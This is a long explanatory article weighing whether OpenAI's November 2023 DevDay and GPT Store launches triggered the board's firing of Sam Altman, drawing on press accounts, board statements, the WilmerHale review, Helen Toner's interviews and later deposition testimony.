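# Did OpenAI's November 2023 DevDay and GPT Store Trigger Sam Altman's Firing?

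## What did OpenAI announce at DevDay, and what happened in the eleven days that followed?

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On 17 November 2023 its board of directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to quit, and within five days the board agreed to take him back. Eleven days before the firing, Altman had opened DevDay, OpenAI's first developer conference, and announced a new language model, versions of ChatGPT that users could customise, and a store for them. Some early press reports, citing unnamed sources, linked the firing to DevDay. The directors who voted to fire him have since said that they lost trust in him over a much longer time.

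### How a nonprofit board came to control the company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that aimed to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task a human can. According to the BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos*, funders committed $1 billion, and OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny part of it in the first few years. By 2019 the price of computing power had made that expectation look naive.

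OpenAI responded by creating a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit's control. Under the terms OpenAI (2019) announced, investors and employees could earn a limited return (at most 100 times the stake for first-round investors), and everything beyond the limit would go to the nonprofit. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. The announcement also described the company as "focusing exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products".

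Shareholders in an ordinary company can usually replace directors who dismiss a successful chief executive, but OpenAI's investors could not. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars but had no seat on the board, and Confino (2023) pointed out in *Fortune* that it could not tell OpenAI what to do. The nonprofit's bylaws let a majority of directors remove any director by written consent, without a formal meeting or warning.

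OpenAI's board had six directors in November 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the president and chairman Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner voted to remove Altman, and their four votes were a majority. Four would not have been enough at the start of the year, when the board had nine members and a majority took five. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd left in the months that followed, well before DevDay.

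### What OpenAI announced on 6 November

OpenAI held DevDay in San Francisco on a Monday. *OpenAI DevDay* (Crouse, 2023), a report from the day, lists announcements of a more powerful version of GPT-4, customisable chatbots, and a set of developer tools called the Assistants API.

The model was GPT-4 Turbo, successor to the GPT-4 that OpenAI had released in March. In its post for developers, OpenAI described it as more capable, with knowledge of events up to April 2023 and room for more than 300 pages of text in a single prompt. It was also much cheaper for developers, who pay by the token, a word or piece of a word. A thousand tokens of input now cost one cent, a third of the price for GPT-4, and a thousand tokens of output cost three cents, which was half. Paying developers could use a preview from that afternoon, and a stable version for finished products was due "in the coming weeks".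 So people outside the company were already using GPT-4 Turbo when the board voted, and its internal safety review later became a point of dispute.

The customisable chatbots were called GPTs. Without programming, a user could write instructions for one in ordinary language, give it documents to draw on, and choose whether it could search the web, make images or analyse data. *Introducing GPTs* (OpenAI, 2023) included examples such as a GPT that explains the rules of board games. Programmers could also connect a GPT to a database, an email inbox or an online shop. OpenAI presented this as a step towards "agents", systems that carry out tasks in the world, and wrote that it was important to "move incrementally" in that direction. For anyone worried about safety, this was arguably the most significant announcement of the day, because a chatbot that can send email can do kinds of damage that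 one confined to conversation can't. OpenAI also described new systems for checking GPTs against its usage policies.

Subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version for individuals, could try GPTs on the day of the conference. Business customers could start building their own that Wednesday.

At DevDay, OpenAI said it would open the GPT Store "later this month", with leaderboards and a searchable catalogue of GPTs from verified makers. Makers would be able to earn money "in the coming months", depending on how many people used their GPTs. The Decoder noted at the time that OpenAI had not specified what share of revenue they would get.

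OpenAI postponed the GPT Store from November 2023 to early 2024. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches GPT Store, Review System, Management Tools* reports that the company said it was still improving the GPTs themselves. The store opened on 10 January 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT Store for custom chatbots and new ChatGPT subscription* (2024). By then users had made more than 3 million GPTs, but OpenAI's *Introducing the GPT Store* still described the revenue scheme as a plan for the first quarter of the year, starting with makers in the United States. When the directors voted to fire Altman, the store did not exist and nobody had earned anything from it, so if the store upset them, they were objecting to the plan or to how Altman had gone about announcing it.

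OpenAI had already introduced what amounted to a first attempt at an app store in March 2023. Its plugins let ChatGPT call on outside services such as travel and shopping sites. The feature that connects GPTs to outside services grew out of plugins, and developers could carry over their existing ones. A director who disliked the idea of ChatGPT as a platform for other people's software could therefore have objected as early as that spring.

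### From the conference to Altman's return

- Monday 6 November: Altman presents the new products at DevDay.
- The days after the conference: ChatGPT suffers outages and abnormally high traffic. Quartz reported that the service was attracting more cyberattacks as well as more customers, so popularity may not account for all of the trouble.
- Tuesday 14 November: Altman announces a pause in new sign-ups for ChatGPT Plus. In the post, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses New Signups to Manage Overwhelming Demand* (2023) quoted, Altman wrote that the surge in usage since DevDay "has exceeded our capacity".
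- Thursday 16 November: the board votes to fire Altman and to make Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. The date comes from *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.
- Friday 17 November: the directors tell Altman on a video call at about noon and publish the news soon afterwards. In the announcement, OpenAI (2023) gave as the reason that Altman had been "not consistently candid" with the board. Brockman, whom the directors had removed as chairman but meant to keep as an employee, resigns within hours.
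- Sunday 19 November: after a weekend of talks about bringing Altman back, the board instead replaces Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch.
- Monday 20 November: more than 700 of about 750 employees, by Confino's count, have signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigns. Sutskever signs too, and publicly apologises for taking part in the firing. Microsoft offers Altman and Brockman jobs.
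- Late on Tuesday 21 November in San Francisco, by then Wednesday 22 November on the US East Coast: OpenAI and Altman agree on a return. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, also from DeepLearning.AI, lists a new board of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chair, the economist Larry Summers, and D'Angelo, the only director to stay on.

Altman's reinstatement became official on 29 November, as Metz (2023), in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO*, reported.

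OpenAI paused sign-ups two days before the board voted to remove Altman. He attributed the pause to too many customers, which is not an obvious reason to dismiss a chief executive, and the board did not mention it on 17 November. A director could still have taken the overload as proof that OpenAI was releasing products faster than it could handle them. The timing alone does not show that any director did, and establishing it would take a message or testimony to that effect.

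### Four claims about DevDay and the firing

A trigger is an event without which the board would not have fired Altman when it did. A cause can be much older. A director might have distrusted Altman for two years and still have needed a particular event to make them vote on a Thursday in November rather than the following spring. Arguments about DevDay often confuse triggers with causes, and so fail to separate four claims that need different evidence.

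One possibility is that the launches alarmed the board and led to the vote, which would make DevDay a trigger in the full sense. The best evidence for this would be messages from the days after 6 November in which directors react to the announcements and then, for the first time, raise the question of removing Altman. Testimony that the conference made up a wavering director's mind would be nearly as strong. Records of a plan already under way in October would be strong evidence against it. The directors' description of their decision as following "a deliberative review process" is also slightly at odds with a sudden reaction to a product launch, though they gave no dates for the process and ten days of hard thinking might qualify.

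A more modest claim is that DevDay was the latest episode in a longer quarrel over how fast OpenAI should turn research into products. Objections to earlier launches, such as ChatGPT or the plugins, from the same people and in similar terms would support this claim. There is some evidence of a long quarrel. Two days after the firing, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to colleagues that Sutskever and Altman had been clashing more and more over "a variety of issues" (Internal Tech Emails, 2026, *The fate of civilization is at stake*). However, Scott was not on the board and was offering Microsoft's "best understanding", and the issues may or may not have included commercial speed. If the directors' private notes from that autumn turned out to deal with honesty and management but not the pace of releases, the claim would be much weaker. If the claim is true, DevDay was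 part of a cause, but the vote might still have come at the same time without it.

The directors may also have had no objection to the products but seen something about the launches as evidence that Altman was not candid. That would require a specific false statement by Altman to someone, and *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported a candidate. In a video deposition that came out in court in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Murati testified that Altman had once told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the deployment safety board, the internal panel that reviewed risky releases. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no. This exchange connects DevDay with the firing only if OpenAI launched that model there and at least some of the four directors knew about the exchange before 16 November. Even then, the launch would have added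 to the case against Altman but not necessarily started it.

Finally, the launches may have played no part in the firing. Evidence that the case against Altman was complete before 6 November and did not involve GPT-4 Turbo, the GPTs or the store would support this. So would sworn statements from the directors that they did not discuss the conference. A single document from the time of the vote that cites DevDay as a reason would refute it. The board did not mention DevDay on 17 November, but this is weak evidence either way because the directors gave no examples that day.

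The best evidence for deciding among these claims would be the date when the directors began to discuss removing Altman. If they first raised it after 6 November, there is a serious case that DevDay was the trigger. If they were already discussing it in October, the conference did not start the process, and it could be called the trigger only if it won over an undecided director or brought the vote forward. However, OpenAI had announced the conference in September, and Sutskever, as chief scientist, was well placed to know what was coming, so directors talking in October could have been reacting to the plans for DevDay. It therefore matters what they discussed as well as when. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that Murati, Toner and Sutskever began documenting Altman's actions before the vote, and a record of that kind could settle both points.

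## Who said that DevDay set off the firing, and on what evidence?

On the night of 17 November, the technology journalist Kara Swisher posted an account of the firing from unnamed sources. She called DevDay, and the way Altman had introduced the store there, an "inflection moment" of Altman "pushing too far, too fast". She also wrote that Sutskever was "at the center of this", that tensions with Altman and Brockman had been growing "over role and influence", and that Sutskever had won the board over. *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* (Tsai, 2023), a running collection of the early coverage, quoted the post, including the sentence about DevDay.

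Swisher's post attributed the quarrel to rank and influence before mentioning the conference, and calling DevDay an inflection implied that the conflict had already begun. So Swisher was not claiming that a product launch alone caused the firing. The complaint was partly about how Altman had introduced the store, which someone could dislike without objecting to the store itself. Swisher did not specify who had lost patience at DevDay. It could have been Sutskever, the outside directors, or staff who were describing the mood.

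Alex Heath of The Verge gave a similar account, in which opposition to Altman's pursuit of profit came to a head at the conference. The Verge soon dropped this point from its running coverage. That Sunday, *Turmoil at OpenAI*, by Heath and Davis, summarised the crisis so far. It included the board's complaint about candour and the report that Sutskever had been instrumental in the firing, but not DevDay. The omission is not a retraction, but it suggests that The Verge did not regard the conference as one of the main facts of the story.

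### The Washington Post and Axios on 18 November

On the Saturday, the Washington Post published a longer account, *Sam Altman's ouster at OpenAI exposes growing rift in AI industry* (De Vynck, Tiku and Verma, 2023). It described a power struggle between Altman, who was pushing to commercialise the technology, and Sutskever, who was worried about OpenAI's commitments to safety. The article attributed this to "people familiar with the matter" and added that questions remained about what had spurred the board's decision.

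They mentioned the GPT Store as background. They compared its revenue sharing to YouTube's payments to video creators, and wrote that the technology industry saw the store as a sign that OpenAI wanted to be a major player itself, not only a supplier of models to other companies. They did not report any director's reaction to the store. They did report that some employees were uneasy about consumer products and revenue, but that unease had lasted "over the past year", and their source was one person familiar with employees' thinking.

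Their evidence about the outside directors was even weaker. De Vynck and colleagues noted that Toner and McCauley worked for think tanks backed by Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supports work on catastrophic risks from AI, and that Toner had spoken at conferences of a movement close to AI safety. This suggests that both directors cared about safety, but not that either objected to a marketplace for chatbots.

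Axios' *The culture clash behind OpenAI's CEO firing* (2023), published the same day, describes the marketplace as the latest in a series of commercial steps that began with the for-profit subsidiary and continued with ever larger investments and the release of ChatGPT. This is close to the weaker claim that DevDay was one episode in a long quarrel. Axios also noted that the board had still not fully explained its decision.

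### What Hao and Warzel reported in The Atlantic

Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel published "Inside the Chaos at OpenAI" in The Atlantic on 19 November, while talks about Altman's return were still going on. They drew on interviews with ten current and former employees, according to *The Saga at OpenAI* (Hendrix, 2023), an interview with Hao recorded three days later. Their account of the crisis starts with the release of ChatGPT, a year before the firing.

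Hao told Hendrix that OpenAI had attracted some people who were excited about building products and others who came because a nonprofit was in charge and could, if necessary, "slam the brakes" on commercialisation. The division was much older than ChatGPT, since Altman had written to staff about "tribes" within the company as early as 2019. ChatGPT's release convinced both camps that they had been right. About 100 million people were soon using it, which the product camp took as proof of demand and a reason to launch more. The other camp thought the company should slow down because people were using ChatGPT in ways that OpenAI had not foreseen, some of them abusive. In Big Think's *The chaos inside OpenAI*, an interview from shortly after Altman's return, Hao said this camp doubted that OpenAI's staff could predict whether a product would be devastating, when they had neither predicted ChatGPT's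 popularity nor prepared for it.

The Atlantic article also reports that this growth strained the staff. OpenAI had a small trust-and-safety team, which dealt with misuse, and managers had to pull people off other kinds of abuse to handle the most urgent problem. Some employees' mental health suffered. Communication was so poor that people found out colleagues had been dismissed when they vanished from Slack, the company's messaging system. GPT-4 then added to the frustration of the alignment team, which worked on making models follow instructions and avoid toxic or false output. Many members thought that OpenAI had launched GPT-4 and built it into other products too quickly, and that their own safety work on it had been insufficient.

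Hao and Warzel describe alarm among staff and in Sutskever, who grew more worried about the nonprofit's mission as Altman and Brockman encouraged more commercialisation. This is relevant because Sutskever voted for the firing. But the employees' complaints were about ChatGPT and GPT-4, both of which OpenAI had released at least eight months before the vote. The article is therefore good evidence that people inside the company had long disagreed about speed, but not that DevDay alarmed the board.

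When Hendrix asked at the time whether it was still true that nobody knew exactly why the board had fired Altman, Hao answered that "we have no idea, absolutely no idea". Hao also did not know whether Sutskever had been "a central player or just the messenger", though Swisher's sources had sounded certain about that. Hao repeated to Big Think that the actual reason was unknown. But Hao knew the company well, and guessed that the collision between its commercial and nonprofit sides had "very likely" played into the decision.

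Some readers drew a stronger conclusion from the article than Hao did. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) recommended it the next day as strong support for the theory that the whole crisis came from disagreements over speed to market versus safety. The article makes that theory plausible, but it gives much less evidence about whether those disagreements led the three outside directors to act.

### Hao's account in 2025

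Hao later wrote a book about OpenAI, *Empire of AI*, and The Atlantic published an adaptation of it in May 2025, *What Really Happened When OpenAI Turned on Sam Altman*. The adaptation goes back to the summer of 2023, when Sutskever had begun to spend half of his time on AI safety and, at a meeting, spoke about a bunker for OpenAI's researchers. For this piece Hao had far more evidence than in November 2023. According to Slashdot's summary, *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, Hao interviewed more than 90 current and former employees, including executives.

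The complaints in this version are more specific and concern Altman's conduct more than commercial strategy. Sutskever told three board members that Altman should not be the one with "the finger on the button for AGI". The board had already found that Altman had not been forthcoming about a range of issues, including a breach of the deployment safety board's protocols. Shortly before the firing, Altman also seemed to be trying to get around safety processes "for expediency".

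That last complaint could still involve DevDay, because a conference sets a deadline, and people often skip reviews to meet deadlines. In that case, the directors would have objected to what Altman did to get a product out on time. This differs from Swisher's version, in which the problem was how Altman introduced the store. It is closer to the possibility that the launches served as evidence about Altman's honesty.

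### The theory about D'Angelo and Poe

In the days after the firing, some commentators proposed a different motive for one director, Adam D'Angelo. His company, Quora, runs Poe, a platform where people can use chatbots from several developers and make their own. The commentators suggested that D'Angelo voted against Altman because the GPT Store threatened Poe.

The two businesses did overlap, and DevDay looked threatening to smaller companies. The Information headlined its newsletter on the conference "OpenAI's 'Extinction Event' For Other AI Startups" and predicted that several of the product improvements would hurt some high-profile startups. People also had wider concerns about the directors' outside interests. John Loeber, who reconstructed the board's history from tax filings and archived web pages, wrote in a passage quoted by Tsai that the board had had two significant conflicts of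 interest "for several quarters". This explains why people were suspicious, but it isn't evidence of how D'Angelo reacted to the store, and a conflict that had existed for several quarters does not explain why the board voted in November.

D'Angelo did not respond when the Post asked for comment that weekend. De Vynck and colleagues found an interview he gave to Forbes in January 2023, in which he ruled out OpenAI ever becoming "one of the big five technology companies". He hoped it could do more good than it would as "just another corporation that gets that big". If he believed this, he had a reason to dislike the GPT Store that had nothing to do with Poe, and he had expressed it ten months before DevDay. But the same opinion might also have suited his interests as a competitor.

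Firing Altman required at least four votes, so D'Angelo's was necessary, and a private motive could have mattered even if nobody else shared it. But the votes of Sutskever, Toner and McCauley were also necessary, and none of them had a reason to want Altman gone because of Poe.

Later events also count against the theory. Emmett Shear, who replaced Murati as interim chief executive, wrote in a post quoted by the journalist Max Read that he would not have taken the job "without board support for commercializing our awesome models". Shear had an interest in calming the staff, so his statement is weak evidence. It is stronger evidence that Altman returned under an agreement that kept D'Angelo on the board, and that OpenAI opened the GPT Store less than two months later. If D'Angelo had removed Altman to protect Poe, it is odd that Altman's side accepted him as the only director to stay. He may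 have had little power to stop the store by then, but that doesn't explain why they let him keep his seat. The theory remains possible, but there is hardly any evidence for it beyond the fact that D'Angelo ran the company behind Poe while sitting on OpenAI's board.

### How much could the sources have known?

The directors had told very few people what they were planning. The Verge's *What happened to Sam Altman?* (2023) reports that on the Thursday evening, hours after the vote, Altman spoke to a roomful of artists in an Oakland warehouse and seemed relaxed to someone in the audience. Employees learned of the firing at the same time as the public, and Microsoft only moments earlier. In text messages that De Vynck and colleagues saw, OpenAI research scientists said they were shocked. Even senior executives were still asking the board for an explanation on Saturday, according to a memo in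 which the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that the problem had been "a breakdown in communication".

This limits what most insiders could have told a journalist that weekend. Employees could describe from experience how Altman and Sutskever had been getting on, or what people in the office thought of DevDay, but they could only guess what had finally persuaded four directors to fire Altman. Swisher's unnamed sources may have included someone closer to the decision, since the post described how Sutskever won the board's support, but readers had no way of knowing.

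One of The Information's reports, which Tsai quoted, shows how such a guess could turn into an explanation. At a staff meeting after the firing, at least two employees asked Sutskever whether it amounted to a "coup" or a "hostile takeover". He said it did not, and that the board had been doing its duty to the nonprofit's mission. The reporters wrote that, to some employees, the question implied Sutskever might have felt Altman was commercialising the software too quickly. That may have been a good guess, but those employees were interpreting their own colleagues' question, not something Sutskever had said.

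Two other early reports in Tsai's collection apparently drew on sources closer to the board, and both concerned honesty. The journalist Eric Newcomer wrote, citing sources, that some directors felt they could not oversee the company because they could not believe what Altman told them. Kali Hays reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that Sutskever had passed on two explanations supposedly from the board, that Altman had given two people the same project and that he had given two directors different opinions of the same employee. These explanations were also second-hand, and employees found them baffling, but neither involved DevDay or the pace of product launches.

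It is also hard to tell how many of the accounts were independent. Swisher, Heath and the Post's reporters all relied on unnamed sources, and they may have shared some of those sources or heard from people who were repeating one another. Hao warned Hendrix that there had been many leaks and that it was "really unclear who is driving the narratives". Some of the sources probably had reasons to prefer one story to another. Altman's supporters could put him in a better light by saying that he had moved too fast than by saying that he had misled the board. Hendrix suspected that the company benefited too, because linking the firing to fears about rapid technical progress made its products seem powerful. Several articles with the same explanation should therefore count for less than several witnesses would, though the reports may still be true.

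### Were the plans news to the board?

The GPTs and the store were not secret before DevDay. On the day of the conference, The Information reminded its subscribers that it had reported "months ago" on the ability to create custom chatbots and on plans for an "app store" for them. Any director who followed news about the company had a fair chance of knowing about both, so the store's existence alone is unlikely to have shocked four directors into firing the chief executive.

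Advance reporting is weaker evidence against what Swisher actually wrote, which was partly about how Altman introduced the store. A director could have known for months that OpenAI was working on a marketplace and still have been unpleasantly surprised by the date, the promise to share revenue, or the scale of the launch. A director could also have resented learning about such plans from a newsletter instead of from Altman. But that grievance would have been about not being kept informed, which is closer to the board's stated complaint than to a dispute over commercial speed.

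A later report in The New York Times makes it even harder to treat DevDay as the start of the affair. *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, the version syndicated in the Star-Advertiser, says that Sutskever and the three outside directors had been talking behind Altman's back "for months" because they believed he had been dishonest and should no longer lead the company. DevDay took place on 6 November, only ten days before the vote. If the report is right, the four were already discussing Altman's fitness for the job before the conference, which could at most have helped them make up their minds.

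## What reasons have the directors and OpenAI given?

In the announcement OpenAI published on 17 November, the four directors who had voted to remove Altman wrote that his lack of candour with the board was "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities" and that they had lost confidence in him. They came closest to discussing commerce near the end, where they wrote that despite OpenAI's "dramatic growth", the board still had to put the mission first. That is an ordinary description of what a nonprofit board is for, though it could also hint at a quarrel over commercial speed.

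Sutskever told the staff a little more, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. He linked Altman's removal to the mission of building AGI for everyone's benefit, which some employees again took as a complaint about speed. His explanation matters because he had voted, but a director who simply thought Altman was lying could have said the same thing.

In a memo to staff on 18 November, which Axios obtained, chief operating officer Brad Lightcap said the board had not fired Altman over malfeasance or anything to do with OpenAI's financial, business, safety or security practices. Lightcap had not voted on the firing. He was passing on what executives had managed to learn from the board, when he badly needed to reassure employees and customers. His denial covered OpenAI's safety practices, but not whether Altman had told the directors the truth about them.

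On the night of Sunday 19 November, the four directors defended their decision in a memo to staff, The New York Times reported. They wrote that Altman's behaviour and lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company, but they still gave no examples.

Emmett Shear, who had not voted either, became interim chief executive that night. At about one in the morning he posted that he had checked the board's reasoning before accepting the job. The board "did not remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety", Shear (2023) wrote, and its reasoning was "completely different from that". Some readers thought the word "specific" left room for a more general disagreement about safety. In a later interview Shear said that, in his personal view, Altman and the board did not differ significantly on how soon powerful AI would arrive or how dangerous it was.

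It is unclear how much the directors had told Shear. Gizmodo, citing Bloomberg, reported that he threatened to quit if the board did not tell him why it had fired Altman, and inferred that he had taken the job knowing nothing about the reason. That inference goes too far, given what Shear wrote in his post, but the explanation he had received evidently did not satisfy him. His post is good evidence of what the directors told him, but weaker evidence of why they fired Altman.

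### The WilmerHale review

The departing directors made an independent inquiry a condition of leaving. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board after the vote, formed a committee to oversee the inquiry. OpenAI (2023) announced on 8 December that they had chosen the law firm WilmerHale. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024.

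According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale found that the board's decision arose from a "loss of trust between the prior Board and Mr. Altman", not from concerns about "product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances", or the company's statements to investors, customers and business partners. When Taylor described the findings on a call with reporters, he mentioned safety, finances and statements to customers but not the pace of development, according to OODA Loop (2024). People who relied on coverage of that call could easily have missed that WilmerHale had ruled out the pace of development, the finding most relevant here.

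This is the most direct denial of the DevDay theory issued on OpenAI's behalf, because Swisher's phrase "too far, too fast" describes a complaint about pace. But the same lawyers also found that the post of 17 November had accurately stated the directors' reasons, so they accepted that the four had fired Altman because they thought he was not candid. They concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal", which means that the board was free to fire him but did not have to, not that he had been honest.

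WilmerHale also criticised the directors for acting on "an abridged timeframe", without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. Whatever hurried the directors might count as a trigger, but OpenAI did not explain the haste in the summary.

There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on the review. Taylor and Summers got their seats through the agreement that brought Altman back, and they chose the lawyers and received the findings. By March 2024 OpenAI had an interest in describing the firing as a breakdown in relations between individuals, since a dispute over unsafe or rushed products would have worried its customers. D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman, was still a director when Taylor announced that the board had "unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders. He may have changed his mind or thought that another fight would destroy the company.

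OpenAI never released a written report, and people involved in the inquiry later said the lawyers had not written one. The lawyers briefed Taylor and Summers orally, and Taylor said there had been "no need for a formal written report". Several people close to the inquiry complained that it focused on finding clear crimes and on the events of November, and neglected Altman's longer record on honesty. Some of the lawyers replied that they had followed the facts wherever they led. Without a report, outsiders can't tell which directors denied that pace was a concern, or whether any of the 30,000 documents suggested that it was.

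### What Toner has said about the firing

Helen Toner, who voted to fire Altman, has given the fullest public explanation of any director. In December 2023 she told the Wall Street Journal that the decision was about a lack of trust, not AI safety, according to The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"*. Her remark that OpenAI's collapse could be "consistent with the mission" had made her look like an opponent of the company, but she said she was responding to intimidation by an OpenAI lawyer.

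Toner said much more in May 2024 on a podcast, The TED AI Show. Fortune (2024) quoted a post in which she called it her first long interview since the investigation had closed. She said that Altman had for years made the board's job difficult by withholding information, misrepresenting what was happening at the company and "in some cases outright lying to the board".

One of Toner's examples was the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Altman had not told the board in advance, and she said "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter". In a reply quoted in *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, Altman said that OpenAI had seen ChatGPT as a low-key research release, that the model behind it had been available for about eight months, and that he had talked a lot with the board about release plans. The evaluation concludes that the episode would be serious only if Altman had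 broken a rule or expectation set by the board, and nobody has made one public. That seems fair, since almost nobody at OpenAI foresaw how popular ChatGPT would be.

The ChatGPT example is also the closest to DevDay, because it involves a product launch that surprised directors. If the GPT Store had surprised them in the same way ten days before they voted, it would have been a more recent example than one from the previous year.

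Toner complained that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in other AI companies. She said he had meanwhile constantly presented himself as an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. This mattered because OpenAI limited how many directors could have a financial stake. OpenAI replied that Altman had no personal investment or financial interest in the fund, and that putting it in his name had been the quickest way to start. By April 2024 he no longer owned it. OpenAI's reply addresses whether Altman stood to profit, but Toner had also complained that the directors didn't know.

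She also said that Altman had "on multiple occasions" given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not know how well those processes were working. She gave no details in the interview, but two episodes that have since become public make her complaint much easier to understand.

At a meeting in December 2022, Altman assured directors that a safety panel had approved various features in GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Toner asked for the documentation and learned that the panel had not approved the two most controversial features. One let users fine-tune the model, or adapt it to particular tasks, and the other deployed it as a personal assistant.

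As McCauley left the meeting, an employee took her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT there without completing a required safety review. Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI at the time, said of the episode that it "just was kind of completely ignored".

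Neither episode led to a security crisis. But in the first, Altman had told directors that a check had taken place when it hadn't, and in the second, he hadn't mentioned that Microsoft had skipped one. A director could have thought that all of these products were harmless and still concluded that the board couldn't rely on Altman to tell it whether OpenAI was following its own rules.

Complaints about commercial speed also reached the board. After GPT-4 came out, Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, told directors by email that OpenAI was "prioritizing the product and revenue above all else". The directors thus knew about the wider dispute over commercialization months before DevDay, but Toner did not list it among the reasons for the vote.

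### The weeks before the vote

Toner said the decisive events came in October 2023, when two executives told the board about experiences with Altman that they had not felt comfortable sharing before. They described a toxic atmosphere, used the phrase "psychological abuse", and said they did not believe he could or would change. They also sent screenshots and other documents that they said showed him lying or manipulating people. Toner acknowledged that the executives had since tried to play down what they had said.

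Toner also said that Altman lied to other directors to get her off the board after she co-wrote a research paper that seemed critical of OpenAI and kinder to a competitor, Anthropic. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* quotes a New York Times report that Altman told other directors McCauley wanted Toner removed, and that McCauley called this "absolutely false" when they asked her. Altman publicly said he "respectfully, but very significantly" disagreed with Toner's recollection of events, but did not specify which parts.

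According to Toner, this dispute happened in late October, "when we were already talking pretty seriously about whether we needed to fire him". If she is right, the directors were considering firing Altman before he went on stage on 6 November. She was speaking six months later and had a reputation to defend, so her dates need checking against documents from the time, but they are specific enough for that.

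Toner also offered an explanation for the haste that WilmerHale criticised. By her account, the four directors discussed the complaints intensively for several weeks. Once they had decided, they told almost nobody except their lawyers, because they expected Altman to do everything in his power to stop them if he found out. They would have had the same concern if OpenAI had not held DevDay.

Toner did not mention DevDay or the GPT Store on The TED AI Show, or when she discussed the firing in *Helen Toner*, a 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Her silence is some evidence against the DevDay theory because she had been asked for the long version of events and gave one. She said on The Cognitive Revolution that she still had confidentiality obligations and was not sharing everything, but that the rest was "almost like boring detail" and would not dramatically change the picture.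 She also said it was "totally false" that a staff letter about a research breakthrough called Q* had prompted the decision. She has not denied the DevDay theory in the same way, but neither interviewer asked her about it.

Of the directors who voted to fire Altman, Toner and McCauley have come closest to blaming commercial pressure. In an article in The Economist, *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, Toner and McCauley (2024) drew a general lesson from OpenAI that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", and used it to argue for regulation. They attributed the firing itself to long-standing patterns in Altman's behaviour, which they believed had undermined the board's oversight of important decisions and internal safety protocols. They stood by the firing and, as Business Insider noted, cited statements from senior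 leaders at the company.

### Do the two accounts conflict?

Taylor answered Toner in a statement that the podcast's host read at the end of the episode. He said he was "disappointed that Ms. Toner continues to revisit these issues" and repeated the review's finding that the decision had not been based on concerns about product safety or the pace of development. He added that more than 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return. In The Economist, he and Summers rejected Toner and McCauley's claims and wrote that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" during six months of nearly daily contact.

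Most of this is about whether the directors were right to fire Altman. Employees' loyalty and Altman's later conduct towards a different board are very weak evidence of what the four directors believed in November 2023. Taylor and Summers also wrote that the review had rejected the idea that any AI safety concern "necessitated" replacing him. Toner's complaint was that Altman had misinformed the board about safety processes, not that a safety concern required his replacement. A director can object to being misinformed without thinking that a product is dangerous or that its makers are rushing.

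Toner's account and OpenAI's summary can therefore both be true. They differ on whether Altman deserved to lose his job, but both describe a board that had stopped trusting him, and neither describes one that wanted slower product launches. This agreement is better evidence than either account alone because Toner had no reason to help Taylor. If she had wanted to justify the firing to people worried about AI, complaining openly about reckless speed would probably have won her more sympathy than complaining about missing paperwork.

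That makes it less likely that the directors voted because the DevDay announcements alarmed them, or mainly because of a quarrel over commercialisation. It does not rule out the narrower possibility that Altman misled someone about the safety approval of a model launched there. In that case, the directors would have been objecting to his lack of candour, and WilmerHale's finding about the pace of development would still be correct.

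## What do the internal documents and sworn testimony show about timing and about GPT-4 Turbo?

Most of the sworn evidence about the firing comes from *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission. The firing was a side issue in the case, and Musk's lawyers asked about it mainly because witnesses who thought Altman had deceived them would damage his credibility. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) contains extracts from several depositions that the court unsealed before the trial. The trial began in Oakland in April 2026, and jurors heard from Toner and McCauley (Fortune, 2026).

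The verdict in May was based on the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a claim, so no court has ruled on why the board fired Altman or whether he lied to anyone.

### When did the move against Altman begin?

| Event | Date | Before or after DevDay? |
|---|---|---|
| Murati lists her complaints about Altman in writing | 30 September 2022 | Before |
| Sutskever begins to consider Altman's removal | Autumn 2022 or earlier | Before |
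| Sutskever asks Toner for a private call | Late September 2023 | Before |
| Sutskever and Murati talk to the three outside directors | The next few weeks | Began before |
| Altman promotes another researcher to Sutskever's level | October 2023 | Before |
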